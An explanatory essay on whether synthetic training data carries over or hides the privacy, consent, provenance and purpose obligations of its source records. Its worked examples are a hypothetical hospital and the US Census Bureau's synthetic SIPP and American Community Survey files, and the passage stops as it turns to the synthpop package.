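# Synthetic training data and the privacy, consent and provenance obligations of its source

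## What synthetic data is and what laundering an obligation would mean

Synthetic data is data that a computer program generates to replace or supplement data collected from the world. It may be a table of invented patients, a set of images of invented faces, or text from a language model. Statisticians proposed the idea more than thirty years ago to let outsiders study confidential records without seeing them, and health bodies in Britain, the United States and Israel have since released synthetic versions of some of their holdings. AI developers adopted it later, mostly because they need a great deal of training data and much of what they want is private, commercially guarded or scarce.

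The *generator* is the statistical or AI model that produces synthetic data. It usually has to learn first from real records, texts or images, which are the *source data*. A *downstream model* is an AI model trained on the synthetic data. The people in the source data were often owed protections, such as secrecy or limits on what others could do with their records. Susser and Seeman (2024), in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, observe that "real" data comes with privacy expectations, consent procedures and security practices, while people tend to assume that synthetic data is free of them.

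Critics of that assumption speak of laundering. By analogy with money laundering, laundering an obligation means passing data through a generator so that a duty attached to the source no longer applies, or nobody can enforce it, even though the reason for the duty still holds. If the reason no longer holds, the duty has ended and there is no laundering to object to.

### One record, four stages

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 1,000 patients with blood disorders. One record belongs to a 52-year-old woman with porphyria, a rare disease, who is the only patient from her small village. She signed a form that lets the hospital use her record for research into blood diseases. A drug company wants to analyse the records, but the hospital will not hand them over. Instead, the hospital trains a generator on them and gives the company a file of 1,000 invented patients. The company uses this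 file to train a model that predicts who will respond to a treatment.

At the start, the hospital holds the patient's record and knows whose it is. It must keep the record confidential and use it only as the consent form she signed allows. It can also trace where each entry came from.

The generator may contain no row for her, but training it uses her record. In *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025) compared guidance from privacy regulators in the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Korea and found that all three treat this training as processing personal information. Data protection duties therefore apply at this stage, but they do not always require the woman's consent. A British hospital could rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in research. The purpose still matters. Pilgram and colleagues think that data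 collected for public health research could very likely be used to make a synthetic file on which researchers rehearse their analyses, but that making one for unrelated marketing would raise doubts. They also advise against disclosing the generator without need, whether the hospital or a contractor holds it, because the generator itself may leak information about her.

The company's file now has 1,000 rows, and she may not be safe even though none of them is hers. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, call it naive to assume otherwise. A generator can *overfit*, meaning it reproduces its source data too closely instead of learning the general pattern, and an invented patient may then resemble her in every detail that matters.

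Overfitting is a fault, and a careful hospital can try to avoid it. There is a deeper difficulty, which Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out formally. Write *S* for the source data, *G* for the generator and *S′* for the synthetic file it produces. The company wants to run some analysis *f*, and the file is useful to it only if

*f*(*S*) ≈ *f*(*S′*)

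for every analysis it cares about. The woman, whose record is *x*, needs something else. Whatever attack *A* an outsider tries, the result should look much the same whether or not her record was in the source:

*A*(*G*(*S* without *x*)) ≈ *A*(*G*(*S* with *x*)).

These two conditions are in tension. Suppose the file is guaranteed to give the correct number of porphyria cases among all the patients, which is four, and among patients from outside the village, which is three. Subtracting the second number from the first reveals her diagnosis. Avoiding that pair of questions would not solve the general problem. Kulynych and colleagues cite a 2003 result showing that an attacker can reconstruct a secret fact about most people in a dataset from accurate enough answers to a number of simple questions roughly proportional to the number of people. Inventing the rows does not prevent this, because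 the attack works on the answers. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, lets the hospital choose its place in this trade-off but does not remove it.

By the last stage the company has a model and may have deleted the file. It never held the woman's record and probably never saw her form. If the company now sells the model to an insurer, it is unclear which duty she could invoke, or against whom, because the hospital didn't sell the model and the insurer has nothing with her name on it.

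### Why one duty does not stand in for another

Four duties are at stake in this story. *Confidentiality* requires that the data not reveal private facts about her that came from her record. *Consent* requires that uses stay within what she agreed to. *Provenance* requires keeping and passing on a record of where the data came from, how it was changed and on what terms people may use it. *Value commitments* are promises about the purposes and norms that govern the source data. A hospital might promise patients that their records will never be used to help price insurance. If the source is an AI model, the value commitments include the dispositions its developer trained into it.

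Much of the confusion about synthetic data comes from assuming that protecting confidentiality satisfies all four obligations. Even if nobody can learn anything about the woman from the generator's output, a company that uses the file to plan a marketing campaign has still gone beyond research into blood diseases. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (2025), an article on the European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing health data across borders, raises the broader concern that patients may never have agreed to the generation of synthetic data from their records, or to model training and commercial use. Conversely, the woman could agree to everything and still be exposed because the generator overfits.

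Documenting provenance helps meet the other duties but doesn't fulfill any of them. A full account of how the hospital broke its promise does not undo the harm, but without some account the company cannot know that the promise existed. For synthetic data, the account has to cover how the data was produced as well as its source. Momha (2025) notes in *The Synthetic Mirror* that the origin of a model's knowledge becomes ambiguous when that knowledge comes from fabricated examples. *Synthetic data*, the Swedish National Data Service's guide for researchers, keeps the link to the source by calling a file generated from personal data "synthetic personal data", a term the service admits is somewhat paradoxical. The guide says the file's makers should document their assessment of the risk that someone could identify the people whose data was used.

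Value commitments differ from consent where the law lets the hospital act without asking patients. The hospital then has no consent to violate, but it may have told its patients what their records were for. The British regulator's guidance on anonymisation, which Pilgram, Ko and colleagues quote, advises organisations to "only use anonymous information in ways people would reasonably expect". This advice is not binding law. It also cannot rest on confidentiality, because it concerns data from which, by assumption, nobody can identify anyone.

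Institutions have not settled which obligations attached to source data still apply to the synthetic data made from it. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026), a study of search in clinical documents, used clinical notes written by a language model and reported that the work involved no human subjects and needed no ethics board approval. For *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), the ethics committee of Ghent University Hospital reviewed the protocol for both making and using synthetic discharge letters. The two decisions may be consistent, because the Ghent letters were modified versions of letters the hospital held, whereas the notes came from a general-purpose model and did not describe any particular patient. Calling data synthetic therefore does not by itself settle whether it needs ethics review, and Susser,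 Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, find it unclear whether American rules on human subjects research cover creating or using such data at all.

### Transformed, augmented and simulated data

Lawyers have tried to sort synthetic data by how people make it. Gal and Lynskey (2023), in *Synthetic Data*, grouped methods by their need for collected data. Some methods transform collected data, some reduce the need for it, and some make no direct use of it. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, keep the three groups but argue that what they call ground-truth assumptions matter at least as much. These are the maker's beliefs about the part of the world that the data is supposed to represent.

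*Transformed data*, in their scheme, replaces a collected dataset while preserving chosen statistical properties. For example, a hospital might shift each patient's age and test results at random within a range while keeping the overall distribution. The maker makes assumptions about which properties are worth keeping, and the result is usually further from the truth than the original. The file in the porphyria story is transformed data because it is meant to replace real records.

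*Augmented data* extends a collected dataset to bring it closer to reality. Cofone and colleagues use the example of Amazon's abandoned tool for ranking job applicants, which had learned to mark women down from past résumés, most of them men's. Amazon could in principle have added synthetic résumés of women, but it would have had to make an assumption about the ways in which good female applicants resemble the people it had already hired. If that assumption were wrong, the larger dataset would look more complete without being closer to reality.

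*Simulated data* comes from background knowledge alone. Their examples include games of Go generated from the rules and protein structures computed from biological principles. The protein example is weaker than it looks, because AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system they have in mind, learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. Those structures raise no privacy concerns, but the laboratories may well expect credit for them.

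Go is a clearer case. A program that knows the rules can generate games by playing against itself, and those games would be the same if any given person had never lived. In the notation above, *G* never receives *x*, so the privacy condition holds exactly, whatever the attack. Nobody contributed data, so nobody set terms for its use, and there is no obligation to a source person that could be laundered. The remaining provenance duty is to tell users of the data which rules produced it, and Cofone and colleagues do want makers to disclose their ground-truth assumptions.

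Few simulations of human beings are that pure. Gal and Lynskey mention a programmer who sets the top speed of people in synthetic videos based on having watched people move. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues include Synthea, which generates artificial patients, among the generators that draw on domain knowledge and published statistics. Those statistics derive from real people's illnesses, but the connection is so distant that it is hard to see what any of those people could still claim. A model trained on simulated résumés will eventually read real ones. Its makers owe the applicants fairness because of what the model does to them, regardless of where the training data came from.

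Gal and Lynskey's original yardstick is more useful than its revision for tracing obligations. It measures how much synthetic data derives from real people's data, which shows whether anybody has a claim on it, while the revision's ground-truth assumptions show whether the data is any good. The revision can even mislead here. Cofone and colleagues say that augmented data mostly avoids reidentification because its rows describe hypothetical individuals, but so do the rows in the hospital's file. They do concede that a generator asked to multiply a small minority may produce profiles too close to the few real people it started from.

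### What it means for a file to disclose something

There are three kinds of leak to distinguish. The first, *identity disclosure*, means working out which record belongs to a known person. If a traditionally anonymised file removes names but keeps each row intact, a neighbour who sees a row for a woman of 52 from the village knows whose it is and can read the rest of her record. In a *fully synthetic* file, the generator has produced every value, so no row is hers and the idea of identity disclosure mostly doesn't apply. It still applies to some extent in a *partially synthetic* file, which replaces only the sensitive or identifying values and keeps the other real ones.

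*Attribute disclosure* means learning a sensitive fact about a known person from released data, whether or not anyone finds that person's row. Suppose an insurer knows the ages and home villages of 100 of the hospital's patients, uses the synthetic file to guess their diagnoses, and is right about 85. It then does the same for 100 similar patients of another hospital, whose records were not used to train the generator, and is right about 80. Most of its success comes from general facts about who gets which disease, and only the five extra correct guesses point to the records themselves. If it had been right about only 50 in the second group, the leak would have been serious. The thirteen experts convened by Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues agreed that this kind of comparison with people outside the data is meaningful, and that accurate guesses about such people call for a broader ethical framework.

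Cofone and colleagues would reply that this permits too much. A company can use a synthetic file to infer the sexual orientation of people who were never in the source data, and those people are harmed whether or not any record leaked. That is true, and a baseline will not detect the harm. But the harm concerns the purposes for which the patients or users gave their data, so it falls under consent and value commitments and has little to do with confidentiality towards the source.

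In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a person's details tries to find out whether her record was in the source data. Everyone in the hospital's source data has a blood disorder, so an attacker who learns that the woman's record is in it also learns that she has the disorder.

Researchers often report the success of such an attack as an *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The attack scores each person by how likely they seem to be a member, and the AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Say three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The member with 0.9 outscores all three non-members, and the other two members outscore two each. The member therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

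An average like this can hide the exposure of a few patients. If an attack picks out ten of the 1,000 patients with certainty, because their records are so unusual, but can only guess about the other 990, its AUC is 0.505. That is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the attack would appear to have failed. Cofone and colleagues note that people with rare combinations of attributes are the most likely to remain identifiable after a transformation, and the woman with porphyria is one of them.

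### Where the charge of laundering came from

One early charge of "data laundering" in AI concerned the transfer of data between organisations, not the generation of synthetic data. In *AI Data Laundering*, Baio (2022) complained that companies were outsourcing data collection and model training to universities and non-profit bodies, which made it harder to hold the companies to account for using copyrighted work. Baio called this route from academic to commercial use "a kind of data laundering".

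Other critics have made a similar complaint about synthetic data itself. Earlier in the same year, Arora and Arora had described synthetic patient data in *The Lancet* as a widening legal loophole. Whitney and Norman (2024) argued in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data risks circumventing consent, which could make enforcement harder. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, and its power to do so has rested on the absence of proper consent. They argued that this absence is harder to show when a generator stands between the people and the model. Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) argued more broadly in *Generating reality and silencing debate* that synthetic data moves ethical questions from the collection of data to its production, where fewer people think to ask them.

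Artists took up the word "laundering" in 2025. In Fast Company's *Synthetic data is the new AI gold rush*, the film concept artist Reid Southen described how a company could train a model on copyrighted pictures, generate variations, remove the originals from its dataset, and then declare its training set clean. He didn't name any company that had done this. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies AI companies for respecting creators' rights, spoke of "copyright laundering" but also called synthetic data a legitimately helpful way to extend a dataset. OpenAI replied that it creates synthetic data "in line with relevant copyright laws".

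A reasonable argument for synthetic data, older than the complaint about laundering, is that people who work with it do not need to open the real records. Kokosi and Harron (2022), in *Synthetic data in medical research*, present this as a main attraction of the technique, though they add that researchers still need better ways to assess disclosure risk. Susser, Schiff and colleagues, who are critical of much else, grant that a laboratory storing fewer real records has less for an intruder to steal. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues answer the charge that synthetic data is a loophole by reporting that the regulators they studied apply data protection law to the training of the generator and exempt its output only if the remaining disclosure risk is very low.

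This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is watching, but a weaker answer to the charge of laundering, because it accepts the step that worries the critics. Once the risk is low enough, the file leaves the scope of privacy law, and any limit on purpose that depended on that law no longer applies. The defenders are mostly right about confidentiality, since fewer people see real records. The critics' stronger arguments concern consent and purpose, so both sides can be right about the same file.

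### Discharged, passed on or hidden

Each duty therefore has to be checked separately to decide whether a generator has laundered it. A duty is *discharged* if its reason no longer applies to the synthetic data. It is *passed on* if the reason still applies and the next holder knows of the duty and answers for it. It is *hidden* if the reason still applies but the next holder cannot see the duty, or nobody can enforce it. Only hidden duties count as laundered, whether or not anyone intended to hide them.

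Each duty requires different evidence. Testing confidentiality means attacking the synthetic data and comparing the result with a baseline, though a different attack might succeed where one has failed. Checking consent means comparing what people agreed to with what the downstream model does. Provenance can be checked only through the documents that accompany the data. Checking value commitments means comparing the promises made at the source with the downstream uses or, for an AI model, with its behaviour.

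The test gives a mixed result for the hospital. If the best available attacks do no better than chance, even on the woman with porphyria, then confidentiality is discharged, as far as anyone can tell. Most of the provenance is passed on, because the hospital has sent the company a description of the generator and the records behind it. But nobody told the company that the patients had agreed only to research into blood diseases, or that the hospital had promised to keep their records out of insurance pricing. Consent and the hospital's promise are therefore both hidden when the company sells its model to the insurer. The hospital could have prevented this by writing the two limits into the company's licence and requiring any buyer of the model to accept them.

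## Synthetic microdata at the US Census Bureau

Statistical agencies faced the hospital's problem long before hospitals did. They promise to keep people's answers secret, but researchers want those answers as *microdata*, with one record per person, household or business. Tables of totals rarely show how one person's schooling relates to the same person's pay. At the US Census Bureau, this promise is legally binding. McKenna (2019), in *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau’s Disclosure Review Board*, quotes the central clause, section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code. It bars the Bureau from using what people tell it "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", from publishing anything that would let readers identify a person or business, and from letting anyone except sworn staff examine the individual reports.

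The statute therefore covers purpose as well as confidentiality. Consent matters less here than it did at the hospital because the law requires households to answer the Bureau's largest survey.

The older ways of protecting confidentiality all damage the data. Agencies group ages into bands, replace every income above a ceiling with the ceiling (*top-coding*), swap values between records, or add random amounts to values. *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets* (Reiter, 2003) points out that such changes can distort the relationships among variables, and that analysts need specialised methods to correct for them. Synthetic data began as an attempt to avoid this damage.

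### The proposals of 1993

Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that agencies release fully synthetic files in place of the collected answers. That same year, Roderick Little suggested replacing only the risky values, which makes a file partially synthetic. Reiter (2009), in *Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation*, credits both of them with the idea, along with Stephen Fienberg, who wrote about it in 1994.

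Data producers adopted partial replacement before full synthesis. In 2003 Reiter cited the US Federal Reserve, which had replaced the riskiest dollar amounts in its Survey of Consumer Finances, but knew of no data producer that routinely released fully synthetic files. Partial replacement is less sensitive to a bad model because only the replaced values are affected, but it protects people less because each row still corresponds to a real respondent.

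Both proposals relied on *multiple imputation*, a technique that Rubin had developed for surveys with missing answers. Suppose 1,000 people report their age and schooling, but 100 of them refuse to report their earnings. An agency could write the most likely figure into each gap, but analysts would then treat guesses as facts, and their results would look more certain than they are. With multiple imputation, the agency does the following:

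1. It fits a model that predicts earnings from age and schooling, using the 900 people who answered.
2. It draws one plausible set of values for the model's parameters, because 900 people cannot pin them down exactly.
3. For each gap, it draws a random figure from the range that the model predicts for someone of that age and schooling.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, which produces several complete copies of the file.

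The copies agree wherever people answered and differ wherever the agency guessed, so the disagreement among them shows how much the guessing matters.

Rubin adapted this method to protect people by treating everyone the survey had not interviewed as missing data. An agency usually knows a few facts about everyone on the list it sampled from, so it can predict answers for the people it never interviewed and release samples of those predictions. In Little's version, the agency keeps the people it did interview but replaces their risky values with predictions.

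### Combining several copies

An analyst who receives *m* copies runs the same calculation on each. Copy *i* gives an estimate *q*ᵢ, say of average earnings, and a variance *v*ᵢ, which is the square of that estimate's standard error. The final estimate is the average of the *q*ᵢ, written *q̄*. Its uncertainty depends on *v̄*, the average of the variances, and on *b*, which measures how far the copies' estimates spread around their own average:

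*b* = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)² / (*m* − 1).

Reiter's 2003 paper supplied the rule for partially synthetic files and compared it with the existing rules for missing answers and for fully synthetic files. With the terms rearranged, the total variance *T* is

- for missing answers, *T* = *v̄* + *b* + *b*/*m*
- for partially synthetic files, *T* = *v̄* + *b*/*m*
- for fully synthetic files, *T* = (*b* − *v̄*) + *b*/*m*.

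The term *b*/*m* accounts for the added uncertainty from having only *m* copies, and it shrinks as the agency releases more. The other terms differ because the copies vary for different reasons. A partially synthetic file contains the same people in every copy, so *v̄* already measures the uncertainty from surveying only a sample. In a fully synthetic file, every copy contains a fresh sample of people, so *b* also includes the variation from who happened to be in each copy, and subtracting *v̄* removes that variation. Where people refused to answer, *b* is added in full because nobody knows what they would have said.

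Suppose average earnings in four copies are 29, 29, 30 and 32 thousand dollars, and *v̄* is 1.5. The average is 30, and *b* = (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2. If the file is partially synthetic, *T* = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the standard error is about $1,400. If it is fully synthetic, *T* = (2 − 1.5) + 0.5 = 1, and the standard error is $1,000. Under the rule for missing answers, *T* would be 4 and the standard error $2,000.

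So an analyst who does not know how an agency made a file cannot tell how far to trust a result from it, even with every copy. Using the wrong variance rule can also give impossible results. When Reiter applied the rule for fully synthetic files to partially synthetic ones, the variance estimate was negative in all 5,000 runs of a simulation. Here the users of the data need documentation of provenance just as much as the people in the source, although it is usually defended as an obligation to those people.

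### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows American households for several years and asks about their work, income and benefits. The Bureau publishes a version of the answers, but economists also wanted the same people's tax and benefit records, partly because survey respondents misreport what they earn. The Bureau worked with the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and researchers at Cornell University to link nine groups of respondents, the earliest from 1984 and the latest from 2008, to the earnings on their W-2 tax forms and their retirement and disability benefits.

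The linked file, which its makers call the Gold Standard File, covers roughly 783,000 people. It could not be published because anyone who matched its rows to the already public survey file could have attached decades of tax records to the survey's respondents. Outsiders can use the SIPP Synthetic Beta instead.

Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, describe how the Bureau made the synthetic data. Staff worked through the variables in sequence. For each one, they fitted a model to the confidential file, then drew a new value for every record, using the synthetic values already drawn as predictors. They did this four times to produce four copies. The Bureau calls the result fully synthetic because a model generated all the values, but the method does not quite match Rubin's proposal. The Bureau replaced the values in each respondent's row, whereas Rubin would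 have sampled new people.

According to the Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, staff tested the file before release and judged that the chance of linking one of its records to an actual person was negligible. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board and the corresponding officials at the tax and social security agencies then approved the file. Researchers apply for access with a short project description and a list of variables. The Bureau rejects an application only if the file lacks the variables the researchers need, regardless of the project's purpose.

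The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file alone, and offers *validation* against the confidential file. A researcher writes a program, gets it to run without errors on the synthetic copies, and sends it in. Bureau staff run it on the confidential file, check the output for disclosure risks, and email back whatever passes. The Census Bureau's *Guidelines for Requesting Results of Analysis on the Confidential Data*, written for an earlier version of the synthetic file, required researchers to base their calculations on groups of at least ten people, leave out every minimum and maximum because each could disclose one person's value, and round most estimates to three significant digits.

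Validation is free, but the Bureau limits how much output each project may have. Validation takes staff time, and every validated number is a true statistic about confidential records. Enough true statistics can expose individuals, as the two porphyria counts did. Stanley and Totty list this loss of privacy among the drawbacks of the service. A more accurate synthetic file would need fewer validations, but they expect it would also carry more privacy risk itself because it would be closer to the original.

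### How accurate the file is

Stanley and Totty, who both worked at the Bureau, computed more than 500 statistics on both the synthetic and the confidential file. The median difference was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as average earnings, and 24% for results from regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with another while holding other variables fixed. In the regressions, the two files gave an effect in the same direction 79% of the time and the same conclusion about its statistical significance 63% of the time.

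These overall figures combine some very good results with some useless ones.

| Result | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in earnings after a man became eligible for the Vietnam draft | 11.43% | 11.65% |
| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, against not finishing high school | 328% | 453% |
| Gain from a year of schooling, using changes in the same person's earnings | 7.7% | 4.2% |
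| Gain from a year of schooling, estimated through quarter of birth | 22% | 11–13%, not significant |

The draft result is impressive because eligibility depended on a lottery over exact birth dates and affected only a few birth years. The last row shows that the synthetic file lost the real but weak link between birth quarter and schooling. Children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they reach the legal leaving age with less schooling, and economists use this chance difference to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability.

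A more predictable failure appeared when Stanley and Totty added each state's minimum wage to both files and looked at teenagers' pay. Pay rose when the minimum wage did in the confidential file, but not in the synthetic one. The data used to build the generator did not include minimum wages, so it was not designed to preserve their relationship with any other variable.

The two economists regard their figures as a lower bound, since the method dates from 2003 and better ones exist. They also treat the confidential file as the truth, although surveys and tax records contain errors. Even as a lower bound, the figures are low for anyone who hoped to use the synthetic data in place of the confidential file.

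### A synthetic American Community Survey

The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey, is the source of most local figures on income, housing and work between censuses. Researchers can download a sample of its records, the Public Use Microdata Sample, which the Bureau protects by coarsening, top-coding and altering some values. In 2026, Bureau staff reported research testing whether a fully synthetic file could offer more.

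In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani first draw the synthetic households' locations from those of real households, then generate the remaining variables one at a time with decision trees. A tree sorts the real records by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is over 40 or has a degree, into small groups called *leaves*, whose members have similar values of the variable being predicted. To give a synthetic person an income, the program follows the tree to the matching leaf and picks one of the real values there at random. A synthetic row may therefore contain a figure that a respondent really gave, even though the row as a whole is new.

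The researchers generate a few key variables for the members of a household together, because drawing ages separately could make a mother younger than her son. They generate the remaining variables person by person.

To measure accuracy, they assembled a bank of questions that includes about 1,700 results from statistical models. Nearly 300 of these cannot be computed from the existing public file because coarsening or top-coding has removed the necessary detail. For the rest, they checked whether each file led to the same conclusion as the confidential data: a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, or no significant effect. The conclusions matched 90% of the time for the synthetic file and 94% for the existing public file. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 63% for the SIPP file because the two studies used different statistics, though newer methods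 probably explain some of the difference.

In a more original test of confidentiality, the researchers imagined an intruder who had obtained the unprotected survey records and matched them to government or commercial files containing names. They used a key that links the records correctly to confirm which households the intruder would have identified. They then took synthetic data made with and without those households in the source, and counted in each case how many of the identified records had at least one similar synthetic record. They did this for Alabama, North Dakota and Pennsylvania.

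Within a whole state, most of the identified records had a look-alike whether or not they had been in the source, and the share with a look-alike differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between the two cases. Within the same local area, most records had no look-alike, and the difference was at most 2.5 points. This test applies the privacy condition from the hospital example. The attack *A* is a search for look-alikes, and its result hardly changes when the record *x* is removed from the source. An intruder who finds a synthetic family resembling the neighbours therefore learns little about whether the neighbours' answers were in the survey, because such families appear about as often when those answers are left out.

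The design also addresses a criticism of the Bureau's earlier research. In one experiment, the Bureau reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census but did not work out how many of its matches would have occurred by chance. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, and David Van Riper criticised this omission and calculated that most would have. Generating the file with and without the households provides the missing comparison with chance.

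The test has several limits. A gap of 2.5 points matters more where look-alikes are rare. If 2.5% of households had a look-alike when they were outside the source and 5% when they were in it, finding one would double the odds that a household had taken part. Freiman and colleagues report the gaps but not the shares, so readers cannot calculate this change in odds from their figures. The shares are also averages, so a household as unusual as the woman with porphyria could be badly exposed with little effect on them. A search for look-alikes also cannot show whether an intruder could use the file to infer a known person's income, which requires other measures. Finally, a low result under one attack does not provide the mathematical guarantee against all attacks that differential privacy would.

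Freiman and colleagues conclude that synthetic data is a viable path forward and want a validation service to go with it. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it would not justify releasing the file without further tests.

### What data users object to

Ruggles has also been a leading critic of synthetic data. In a 2019 paper on privacy methods and census data, he and his colleagues argued that a synthetic file contains only the relationships its makers put into the model, and so is poorly suited to discovering anything unexpected. The loss of the minimum-wage effect supports their argument. Decision trees weaken the objection somewhat, since they can find many relationships that no statistician specified in advance, but they cannot find a connection to data they were not given. The Bureau's bank of questions has the same limit, because it can contain only questions that somebody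 has thought of.

Defenders answer that validation ensures accuracy. *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) presents synthetic data as one tier of an access system in which outsiders develop their analysis on the public file and get final results from the confidential one.

Validation exposes effects that exist only in the synthetic file before anyone publishes them, but it works badly against missed discoveries. When the synthetic SIPP file led to a different conclusion, it was almost always because an effect that was significant in the confidential data was no longer significant in the synthetic data. A researcher exploring the file will see nothing there, drop the idea, and never ask for validation. The critics seem right to me on this point, and a faster validation service would not help.

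### The order of June 2026

The argument over accuracy then moved from journals to the government when, on June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, signed Department Administrative Order 216-26. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) sorts methods for protecting published statistics into three categories. The Bureau must prefer *coarsening* (publishing less detail, for instance by rounding or grouping). It may use *suppression* (withholding values) as a last resort, but may not use *noise infusion* for any statistical product.

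The Department defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Synthetic data does not obviously fit this definition, since a generator replaces values instead of adding to them. Older Census Bureau standards listed synthetic data generation and noise infusion as separate techniques. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* also lists them separately among its candidate methods.

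In August, however, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* defined noise infusion as adding random changes to data values, and named record swapping and synthetic data as examples. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), summarising a public discussion with the Bureau's leaders that month in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data*, reported that the Bureau still allows methods that involve chance but leave the underlying records intact, such as releasing a random subset of them. The Bureau thus seems to allow the release of only those records that keep their collected values, which rules out synthetic records.

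The stated reason for the ban was accuracy. The Department made accurate and objective information its "primary objective", and the Bureau explained that noise had raised concerns about whether its statistics were accurate and trustworthy. Neither cited a leak from a synthetic file or a failed disclosure test, and George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed. The order is therefore not evidence that synthetic data fails to protect people.

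It is also weak evidence about accuracy. Agreement was four percentage points lower with the synthetic survey file than with the existing public file, but coarsening and top-coding had made nearly 300 of about 1,700 results impossible to compute. Those results are not inaccurate, but they are of no use either. APDU, an association of people who use public data, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that the order worried even critics of the noise in the 2020 census. Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a protest that other leading researchers co-signed.

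The Department can argue that elected governments may decide how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality, since this is a policy question, as the Bureau's leaders told their audience. Noise is also hard to explain to a mayor who wants to know a town's population. Several people in the audience replied that the Department had gone beyond setting a priority and had chosen the technique, which they thought should be left to the agency's experts. Jarosz and colleagues add that the officials offered anecdotes and no solid research to support the change.

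### What the Bureau may still do

The ban still allows the Bureau to use synthetic files for limited purposes such as testing code and validation, provided that they are not the "final public disclosure mechanism". The order does not cover anything the Bureau had already published, or conference papers and journal articles by its employees that carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

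Under these rules, the SIPP Synthetic Beta looks fairly safe. The Bureau released the current version in 2018, and its recommended use, developing a program before validation, is close to the permitted one. A synthetic American Community Survey is a harder case. It would break the rule if it were a public file from which people took their final results, but it might not if it were a file for developing programs, attached to a validation service, which is roughly what Freiman and colleagues propose. The Bureau would then have to make sure that people used the file only for development, and the more accurate it became, the more they would be tempted to take final results from it.

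The order's first visible effect was on ordinary statistics. On August 4 the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey indefinitely. In a letter to the Secretary, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, called the delay a direct result of the order. The Census Bureau released the results on October 29 in its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), and Census State Data Centers (2026) shared an analysis describing them as the survey's first release under the new policy. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to publish the estimates for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027. It expects to complete the survey's transition to the permitted methods by 2029.

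### Who answers for the file

The Bureau was accountable for its synthetic files in a way that the drug company in the hospital example never was. Its duty of confidentiality comes from a statute, rather than from a contract or its own good intentions, and applies whichever technique the Department allows. The order itself contains a clause against reading it in conflict with the law.

The Disclosure Review Board also has to approve each release. It gives every approval a number, which appears on the public page for the SIPP file and in the footnotes of the paper by Freiman and colleagues, so an outsider who doubts a release can identify the exact decision. The tax and social security agencies also had to agree to the release of the SIPP file, which gave them a continuing say in how the records they had supplied were used.

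The Bureau publishes its methods only in part. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* explains to users how staff made the file and offers other organisations an example to follow. But Stanley and Totty report that the Bureau withheld many details of the models so that nobody could reconstruct the original records or link the synthetic ones to the public survey file. A complete account of the file's provenance would weaken confidentiality by helping an attacker, so the Bureau gave outsiders a partial one, while its own reviewers could see the rest.

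The limit on purpose is the least protected of the duties. Title 13 restricts the Bureau to statistical uses, but anyone who downloads a synthetic file can analyse it for any purpose, and the Bureau checks applications only for feasibility. It reports validated results to the tax and social security agencies to document why the file is needed, but work that never goes through validation is not reported. This gap is tolerable as long as the file reveals nothing about particular respondents, because the main reason for limiting their answers to statistical uses was to stop anyone from using those answers against them.

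A researcher who suspects that the generator introduced or removed an effect can ask the Bureau to check the result against the real records, an option that is rare elsewhere. This validation requires keeping those records and paying staff to run other people's programs on them. The Bureau promises the service only as resources permit.

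## Measuring disclosure in a synthetic file

The Census Bureau could test its file by generating it with and without particular households. Organisations with fewer staff need simpler checks. The developers of *synthpop*, a free package for creating synthetic microdata in the statistical language R, have offered some since 2024. By default, synthpop uses decision trees to generate a file one variable at a time, much as the Bureau's researchers did for the American Community Survey.

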